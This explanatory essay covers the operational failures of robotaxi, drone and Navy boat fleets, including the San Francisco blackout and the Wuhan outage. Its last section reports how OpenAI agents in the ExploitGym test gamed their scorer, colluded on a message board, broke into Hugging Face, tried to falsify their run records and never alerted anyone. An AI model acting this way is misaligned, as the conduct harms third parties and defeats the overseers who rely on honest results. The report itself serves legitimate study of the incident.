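On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car might also ask a human agent to confirm that it could go, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

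Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or call them back.

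Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they were recorded as unable to proceed without help. (The county transport authority, SFCTA, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.) Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, at least three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop. The success rate for single crossings was therefore a poor guide to how the fleet affected the city.

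When requests arrive even slightly faster than agents can answer them, a long queue builds up. In a hypothetical case, agents can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars may also block others, which then request help too.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which gives the city's side, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, where the first crew found a car in the way at 2:20 p.m. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent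 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars get off the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative described, at a hearing in January, a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The city's records list three such cases but are probably incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency and the records were not meant to measure the effects of driverless cars.

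### A rule that suited one car

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking each other. Somebody may have to release certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests might make delays much longer than a shortage of agents alone would.

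Waymo's explanation fits part of this criticism. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it conceded that it now needed to match them to the size of its fleet. Each car that stopped to request confirmation was following a rule that was sensible for a single car. Under the distinction drawn at the start between malfunction, gaming and mistaken commands, this was a mistaken standing rule, and the mistake became serious only when many cars applied the rule at once. Waymo has not published enough about how it sorted the requests to settle Smith's other suggestion.

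Waymo's first changes dealt with the shared cause. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information so that they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had created a system for ranking operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. There is no published test of these changes against an outage of the same size.

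### Staffing and the new rules

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. If an answer took 30 seconds, a fan-out of 43 would require each car to drive for 21 minutes between requests. People outside the company cannot check whether the cars do this. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. At the March hearing, Waymo also would not give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet.

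California updated its rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. A California State Assembly (2026) briefing called the update the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and Automotive Fleet reports that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order, so the cars may take longer to get out. The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

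California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* reports that the department also set standards for remote staff, began to require data on immobilised vehicles and gained the power to limit a company's fleet size when safety demands it. The SFMTA had gone further, asking that companies write emergency plans in proportion to their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. Such exercises would be useful because a company can meet the 30-second limit on answering the telephone and still be unable to move the car.

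### Which questions to allow, and which to answer first

A question is worth an operator's time if the answer could change what the unit does and the operator has information the unit lacks. A team can check this by reviewing past answers. If operators have approved 995 of the last 1,000 requests of one kind, most of those requests only took up the operators' time. But the five refusals may have prevented crashes, so the team should look at what they had in common before dropping the question. If all five involved power lines, for example, the drones could keep requesting approval near power lines and stop requesting it elsewhere.

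The operator should first answer the requests where waiting does the most harm. A drone that may have found the walker comes before one with a blurred picture of a rock, even if the picture of the rock arrived first. Units that block others should also get priority. Suppose four drones in the invented search are waiting in a narrow gorge, and the one at the front sent its request last. If the operator takes a minute per request and answers in order of arrival, all four drones wait four minutes, whereas answering the front drone first lets the whole line move after one. The software has to record which drone is blocking which, and it can't do that if it handles every request separately.

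Emergency services need a separate line that routine requests cannot block. On the night of the blackout, the people who most needed a car moved were on hold.

### One answer for the whole fleet

When many units send the same question for the same reason, the operator should answer it once. In the fog, the software could detect that three drones have sent questions about visibility within a minute and show the operator a single question covering all twelve drones. This would cut both the operator's work and the last drone's wait from twelve minutes to one.

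A shared answer also spreads any mistake to every unit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey described one case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The company had assured the senator that its cars could reject an agent's advice. The same error in an instruction to the whole fleet could affect thousands of cars.

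The instruction therefore needs limits on where, when and under what conditions it applies. During the blackout, police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections, where "treat dark signals as four-way stops" would have been the wrong order. A safer version would apply only in the area without power, expire after an hour unless somebody renewed it, and exempt intersections where a person was directing traffic. The operator should also consider what happens if every unit obeys at once. Sending one drone home in fog works well, but if all twelve are sent home together, they will queue at the landing pad again.

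### When to add operators

If units often wait too long on an ordinary day, the team needs more operators or fewer questions. Extra operators are less effective against a sudden surge of questions. The table shows how long the last of the twelve hypothetical drones waits if all send a question at once and each answer takes a minute.

| Operators | Last drone's wait |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 minutes |
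| 2 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 1 minute |
| 12 | None |

Adding a second operator saves six minutes, while the last six operators together save only one. By the same arithmetic, a large fleet would need many more operators to keep waits short when many cars need help at once. Suppose 829 cars asked for help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds. If all 70 of Waymo's agents worldwide worked only on these requests, the last car would still wait five and a half minutes. Cutting that wait to 30 seconds would take 415 agents, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

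A more realistic approach is to staff for busy ordinary days, keep others on call, and summon them at the first signs of a shared problem. In San Francisco, the surge in requests came about five hours after the first traffic signals went dark. The other option is to reduce the number of units early, while the operators can still cope, because cars on their way to a depot may have to cross the same dark intersections. Reports of stuck driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

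## Stopping a group and choosing its fallback

Taking units out of service relieves the operators only if each unit has a safe way to stop. A unit's fallback is what it does by default when it is unsure, faulty or out of contact. Most fallbacks are to stop in place, move to a safe place nearby, return to base, or carry on with the last orders.

Stopping in place is the simplest fallback because it requires no map and very little sensing. Whether it is safe depends on the machine and its surroundings. A car can stand still for days, but if it stops in a traffic lane, somebody may drive into it. A drone uses battery power while it hovers. Suppose one of the invented search drones loses radio contact when it is four minutes' flight from the landing pad and has twelve minutes of battery left. It can hover for at most eight minutes before it has to leave for the pad, so stopping only postpones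 the choice of what to do next.

Moving to a safe place removes the obstruction, but it requires more of a machine that may have just lost a sensor. A car with failed cameras is probably better off stopping where it is than crossing two lanes blind. Returning to base requires a known position, enough energy and room at the base. Carrying on suits work where old orders stay useful, as they did when the OFFSET rovers kept covering their area during network outages. The drawback is that the operator cannot call off a drone that is out of contact, even if a helicopter enters the valley it is searching.

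A designer can also put these actions in sequence. The invented drone could spend up to three minutes finishing its square, climb to 120 metres and look for a signal for two minutes, and then fly home. It would land with at least three minutes of battery left.

### When every unit falls back at once

That sequence works well for one drone behind a ridge. But if the operator's transmitter fails, all twelve drones lose contact together. They climb to the same height, where they may meet each other or the helicopter, and look for a signal that has stopped. Then they all leave within about three minutes of each other and queue at the pad again.

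The designer planned for a fault in one drone, but the fault was in something that all twelve share. An average doesn't show this kind of risk. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with its own radio that fails on one evening in 1,000. On average, one car stops per evening, and one tow truck can deal with it. Now suppose the radios never fail, but all the cars depend on one server that fails on one evening in 1,000. The average is still one stopped car per evening, but now all 1,000 cars stop at once, about once every three years. A safety report that gave only the average number of stops per car would be the same in both cases.

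Either the unit itself or a central program can choose the fallback. A unit that chooses its own can act immediately, without a communication link, but it can't detect whether other units are also in trouble. A central program can count the units in trouble and send each to a different place, but only while it can reach them.

The best compromise is for the central program to decide in advance. While the link works, it can send each drone its own height and its own delay before flying home, which spreads out the landings as the different return levels did. Each drone stores these values and uses them if the link fails. The program has to keep them up to date, because a drone that has flown further out or used more battery may no longer have enough charge to wait that long and still get home. A drone that can still communicate with its neighbours can also check whether they have lost contact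 with the operator. If they have, the fault is probably not in its own radio.

### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the usual figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video. The officer said passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to get out in heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

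One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and that a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. If his account is accurate, the car could still move to a safer place, but something other than its default behaviour had to trigger the move.

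Other passengers got mixed results from the emergency button. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), saw a message to expect staff in about five minutes. He waited ten, pressed the button, and spoke to somebody within seconds. Another pressed the button repeatedly, but the system cut him off each time. He reached customer service only after calling more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The help line received many calls from one cause, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

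### What is known about the cause

The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it would publish the results. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the outage or what it had changed.

More specific explanations are inferences. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because many cars stopped at the same time. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication fault or a weakness in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". They added that the designers of the safe stop may not have considered how a large-scale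 failure would affect traffic. By August, 凤凰网科技 was describing a cloud system failure as fact, although nobody had published findings to support this.

The cars almost certainly stopped because of a shared cause, since independent faults would hardly stop 100 cars in one evening. A broken network link is a reasonable guess, and it fits the messages to passengers. But a bad map or a faulty software update could also stop many cars together, and "network issue" may have been a stock message. The right repair depends on the cause, because a backup link would help with a broken connection but not with a bad map that every car had already received.

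The fallback, stopping in active lanes, was a problem whatever triggered it. Zhu said that affected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside instead.

### Clearing 100 cars

Stopping in place also leaves work for other people. Suppose 100 cars have stopped and five crews are available to clear them, each needing 15 minutes per car, including travel. Each crew has 20 cars to clear, so the last car leaves the road after five hours. The average car blocks its lane for more than two and a half hours. If the cars cause a jam that doubles the crews' time per car, the job takes ten hours.

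Clearing all 100 cars in half an hour would take 50 crews, so improving the fallback is probably cheaper. If 80 of the cars could pull over by themselves, the same five crews could clear the other 20 in an hour. The crews should start with the cars on elevated roads and emergency routes.

When many cars pull over at once, they can run out of free kerb space. At six metres per car, 100 cars need 600 metres, and cars stopping near each other would need the same stretch. A central program could reserve spaces for them in advance, just as it gives each drone its own delay.

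### How the authorities responded

Three ministries responded publicly on 14 April with a safety review, ordering a nationwide programme of self-inspection and calling for better emergency response, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The halt to new permits is less well documented. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed people who said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and the ministries did not respond to either agency, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

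Bloomberg's sources later said the review had ended in late June and that permits were gradually resuming, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go itself had suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. By early August, passengers could order its cars again in some outlying districts, where the roads are simpler.

New national rules will cover the fallback, which the industry calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, more directly. Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a February 2026 draft covering cars that hand control to a human driver when they need help. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a fallback that can move it out of the way of traffic before it stops. The final standard also covers cars that need no driver. It specifies when a car must begin the manoeuvre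 and how to carry it out, and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). In June, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that under the draft, fully driverless cars must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. A car that meets this requirement should still be able to pull over when it loses its link. But approval applies to a model of car, so it may show little about what 100 of them will do on the same road.

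Shanghai has gone further for cars in its test and demonstration schemes. Under measures in force since 30 October 2026, a company must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Each car has its own remote safety officer by default, and a company needs approval to assign an officer up to three cars. At three cars per officer, 100 cars would have 34 officers, but they could do little if the link failed. The company would still have to send staff to each immobilised car within 15 minutes, and the five crews in the invented calculation could not do that for 100 cars at once.

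Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that the national legislature is also considering a road-safety law that would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car is driving itself. This would give companies a stronger reason to avoid fallbacks that break traffic rules.

### The boat that could not get away

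A fallback or safety rule can also fail because the unit is in a situation that its designers didn't account for. On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats at Channel Islands Harbor in California. Support boats were towing them out to sea, with the uncrewed boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy software switched off, when one that ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris suddenly switched to autonomous mode. The fullest account of the incident is a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

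In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres from all other objects. It sped away from the towboat while still tied to it. It then repeatedly sped up and slowed down, swinging from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The towboat's captain had no way to take control. The uncrewed boat then turned and came back fast towards the overturned vessel. Another captain put his boat between the two, and the crew of a third boat pulled the man out. The whole incident lasted three minutes, and he escaped serious injury.

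The 80-metre rule set the boat an infeasible task, because on any line shorter than 80 metres it could not get far enough from the towboat. The harder it pulled, the more dangerous it became. The rule explains why the boat tried to leave, but Manson writes that it remains unclear why it came back.

A simple check at the start might have prevented the accident. The software could refuse to enter autonomous mode if the boat was already breaking one of its rules, as any boat under tow would be. It could also put the engine in neutral if ten seconds of trying to move away had not increased the distance. Neutral is a good fallback for a boat under tow, but a poor one if the boat is drifting towards rocks.

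The Navy told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the boat's engine. It did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. According to Manson, investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved it could control vessels and equipment from different manufacturers. These accounts don't explain why a single accidental message could disable the lock.

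After the accident, the boats got a prominent display of their current mode and a physical button to block accidental commands. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons. The button is the more important change, because a mistaken message from the dock is no longer enough to start a boat.

### The boat that stalled

In July, an uncrewed boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report based partly on videos of the crash, names Saronic and BlackSea Technologies as the makers of the two boats.

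A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Two unnamed people said the Defense Innovation Unit, which later launched the Orchestrator challenge, had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

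Even if a unit's stop is harmless in itself, the unit becomes an obstacle for the others. Suppose one boat follows another at 15 metres per second, 100 metres behind. If the front boat stops dead, the second reaches it in less than seven seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to notice the problem and send an order can't prevent the crash. The second boat has to detect the stopped one itself or receive a warning directly from it. The opposite danger is that one stop spreads to the other units, which is how the invented drones that hovered above the ridge avoided every collision.

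### Which kind of failure each one was

There is no evidence of specification gaming in any of these cases. The June accident began when the boat responded to a mistaken command, which an operator had sent by accident. The 80-metre rule was an earlier mistake of the same kind, because whoever wrote it did not include an exception for towing. The boat's return towards the captain may have been a malfunction.

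The stall in July was a malfunction, but the second boat's behavior is harder to classify. If it should have detected the stalled boat and didn't, it malfunctioned too. If nobody had given it a way to detect or avoid a stopped boat, it correctly carried out an incomplete plan.

The Wuhan cars also fit more than one category. If the link failed and the cars stopped because their rules required it, a malfunction in the shared system triggered a standing rule that was itself a mistake. If the driving software crashed, stopping in the lane may have been part of the malfunction. Only the investigation's findings, which have not been published, could settle this.

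### What to check before launch

A team should list who can start each unit and who can stop it. In June, someone on the dock could start a boat, but the man towing it could not stop it. It is usually sensible to let more people stop a unit than start it, as long as the stop is safe for that machine. A button that cuts the engine suits a boat on a tow line, but a drone in the air needs one that makes it land.

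The team should also measure how long a stop takes, from the decision to stop until the last unit is at rest. The slowest unit matters more than the average, and some units may not receive the order at all. If each of the twelve drones in the invented example has a 10% chance of missing a message, a single stop order reaches all of them only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Sending it three times raises this to about 99% if the losses are independent. They aren't independent when a ridge blocks a drone's signal, because the drone then misses every repeat.

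For this reason, many designs reverse the message. The operator's station sends "continue" every second, and a drone starts its fallback after missing several in a row. The team has to choose how many missed messages trigger the fallback. At ten metres per second, a drone that waits for three travels about 30 metres before it reacts. But if each drone has a 10% chance of missing each message, the group would start around 17 unnecessary fallbacks in a 27-minute search. Waiting for five reduces this to about one unnecessary fallback in every six searches, but each drone travels 20 metres farther before reacting. Either way, if the station fails, all twelve drones fall back at the same time, so the team needs a fallback that is safe for the whole group to carry out simultaneously.

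The team can test the fallback by cutting the link to the whole group in a closed area and recording where each unit ends up. It should repeat the test with some units under tow, on a charger or in somebody's hands, because a rule written for open water or open sky may be impossible to follow in those situations.

People near a unit also need to know what it is about to do. A towboat captain needs to see whether the boat behind him is in autonomous mode, and police at a blocked junction need to know whether a stationary car might drive off. The team should ask someone who has never used the system to stand beside a unit, identify its mode and stop it without calling anyone. On the night of the Wuhan outage, some passengers had only a button and a telephone number, and neither was reliable.

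## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

People can't physically watch a software agent to see whether it has left its task. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of parts of its production systems and copied four private code repositories. The main attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

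The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a group of agents pursuing the wrong goal. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on it, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems.

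### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent gets a target program and one flaw, and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any route other than the intended flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

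From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment. The agents had varying computing budgets, and many ran for days. Some used the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, while others used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model.

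ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. If so, at least that share should have remained unsolved, but OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to only 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Either the estimate is too high, or some models passed impossible tasks by obtaining the flag by a forbidden route. That could easily happen, because OpenAI's scorer checked the flag but not how the agent got it.

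### How a common interest formed

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use did not affect the rest of the program. It had noticed that other agents were fetching software packages from the same internal store. At about 23:00 UTC, it left a message in the store asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

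Most of the agents that used the board went there because of infeasible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks.

An agent with a feasible task has little to gain from agents with different tasks, because an attack on one program rarely works on another. But agents with infeasible tasks all faced the same obstacle, the scorer, so a way around it would help them all. Within hours, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so an agent could calculate its own flag without attacking its target.

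They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had used the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI ran no such check, but over the next four days hundreds of agents worked on ways to defeat it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face's servers. After one agent showed it could read private files there, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 joined in all, but they found little that helped them with the scorer. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out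 the rest on 13 July.

People have disagreed about what the agents wanted. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report still says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to understand the scorer. They had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons. An agent could have several reasons.

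| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged that about 60 of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two categories also overlap, because an agent could want the records of other runs either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions. The difference still matters for prevention, because agents would have had a reason to look for information about the scorer even if OpenAI had kept the answers out of reach.

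### Coordination without an appointed leader

Unlike in the teams described earlier, nobody chose a lead agent here. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began organising the work. It noted in its reasoning that too many agents were duplicating each other's efforts, and it sent out hundreds of assignments.

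While this coordinator was active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the share among all agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

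Of the roughly 70,000 messages that the investigators' software could sort, 53% shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only 5% explicitly coordinated work, such as by claiming a job or proposing a plan. These shares are approximate because the software sorted messages mainly by their opening words.

The agents also developed norms for sharing resources. HOLD meant others should wait, VETO blocked a plan, and an "owner" was responsible for an item. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not reply. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and went ahead when nobody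 answered.

Some conventions spread without any coordinator. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without knowing about each other. The first mailbox stayed empty, but the second agent told others how to use its mailbox, and others adopted the idea. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. At least 19 agents posted keys for this and signed 429 messages. The signatures helped only if agents checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signature it had not checked.

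None of this was in the agents' instructions, so it is a clear case of emergent behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached. However, they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

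Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. To learn what the scorer did, for instance, an agent had to submit its work and arrange for information to reach the board afterwards. The main coordinator appointed "recruiters" to find volunteers, mostly agents with little budget left. Recruiters also pressed agents that had already seen their calculated flag, arguing that the scorer would fail them anyway. One such agent agreed to end its run despite having a very large budget left, writing that its prospects were perhaps already near zero.

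The volunteers took risks. One agent offered to try out a way of restarting its environment and promised to report back, but its run ended right after the test. Ten minutes later, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

A sacrifice like this makes sense if an agent counts the whole group's success. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and an experiment would end its run but has a 1% chance of revealing a method that lets 200 other agents pass. On average, the experiment gains the group two passes and loses it 0.05 of a pass. If the agent counts only its own result, it would give up its 5% chance and gain nothing.

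Each run in the test had its own task and result, so the scoring doesn't explain the sacrifices. Nearly all the agents on the board were copies of one model, which may partly explain them. Similarly, colonies of identical robots in the robot experiment did not evolve to conceal food. But the comparison is loose, because the robots' behaviour came from selection over many generations in the same task.

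Agents did not always put the group first. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer prepared one itself, then removed it minutes before submitting its work. It had decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the little that the others would learn.

### What the agents' reasoning showed

The investigators could read the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked, which is useful evidence but may not record everything that influenced a model. They read samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, each the complete record of a single run, and found that agents often recognised that their actions were unintended. None concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

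Wijk and colleagues believe that agents joined because they expected the board's research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Agents often shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and few seem to have tried to benefit from the board without contributing. The labels in the table are better evidence that agents expected useful research than that they were inclined to help, since nearly all of them wanted information about the scorer but only 21 gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

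Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, but there were exceptions. One agent decided to stay out of the attack, and another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the agent that had proposed it did not send it. The norm of asking for consent, which had helped the agents coordinate the attack, restrained it in this case.

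A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell, but they did not look for a way to report. In ImpossibleBench, giving agents an easy way to stop and ask for help greatly reduced cheating by some of them. The same option might have helped here, at least before the board formed, but neither report describes testing it.

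### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI used a simple search for use of the message board to select about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators had already seen.

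To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. By the same arithmetic as for test runs, one miss in 100 suggests that coverage is above about 95%. But some transcripts have gaps or end early, so the investigators think they have a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents also exchanged some messages outside the board.

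The investigators changed their diagnosis as they got fuller data. Until their third visit, they had thought the main coordinator's name referred to a project phase. If they had stopped after the first visit, they could have described the attack without knowing that this agent existed.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI analysts to read most of them. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators checked what they could, but they cannot rule out that the analysts deliberately misled them. A good next step would be to repeat the main searches with another company's model and have people read a random sample of the transcripts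 in full.

The attacking agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, mostly to deceive the automatic scorer, so the transcripts may contain undetected errors.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free computing. It chose the period the investigators could examine, gave feedback on their drafts and could remove confidential information. Wijk and colleagues say they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators when making some decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the public evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

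### Tracing the failure back

The trouble began with the tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI could have removed those 198, but this might also have removed the hardest feasible tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a stronger model. It would be better to keep them and accept "this cannot be done" as an answer that a person will review.

The goals were also inconsistent. According to the instructions, the method mattered, but the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents had known this, they would probably have submitted their calculated flags and stopped. OpenAI would have got misleadingly high scores, and the agents might never have attacked Hugging Face. Although this doesn't justify a lax scorer, it suggests that agents with no honest way to finish may work hard to find out how they will be judged.

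In the terms used earlier, the infeasible tasks were mistaken commands, and calculating the flag was an attempt at specification gaming. The attack scored nothing, so it did not succeed as gaming, but it supported that attempt. It also broke the written instructions, and there is no sign that the agents misunderstood them.

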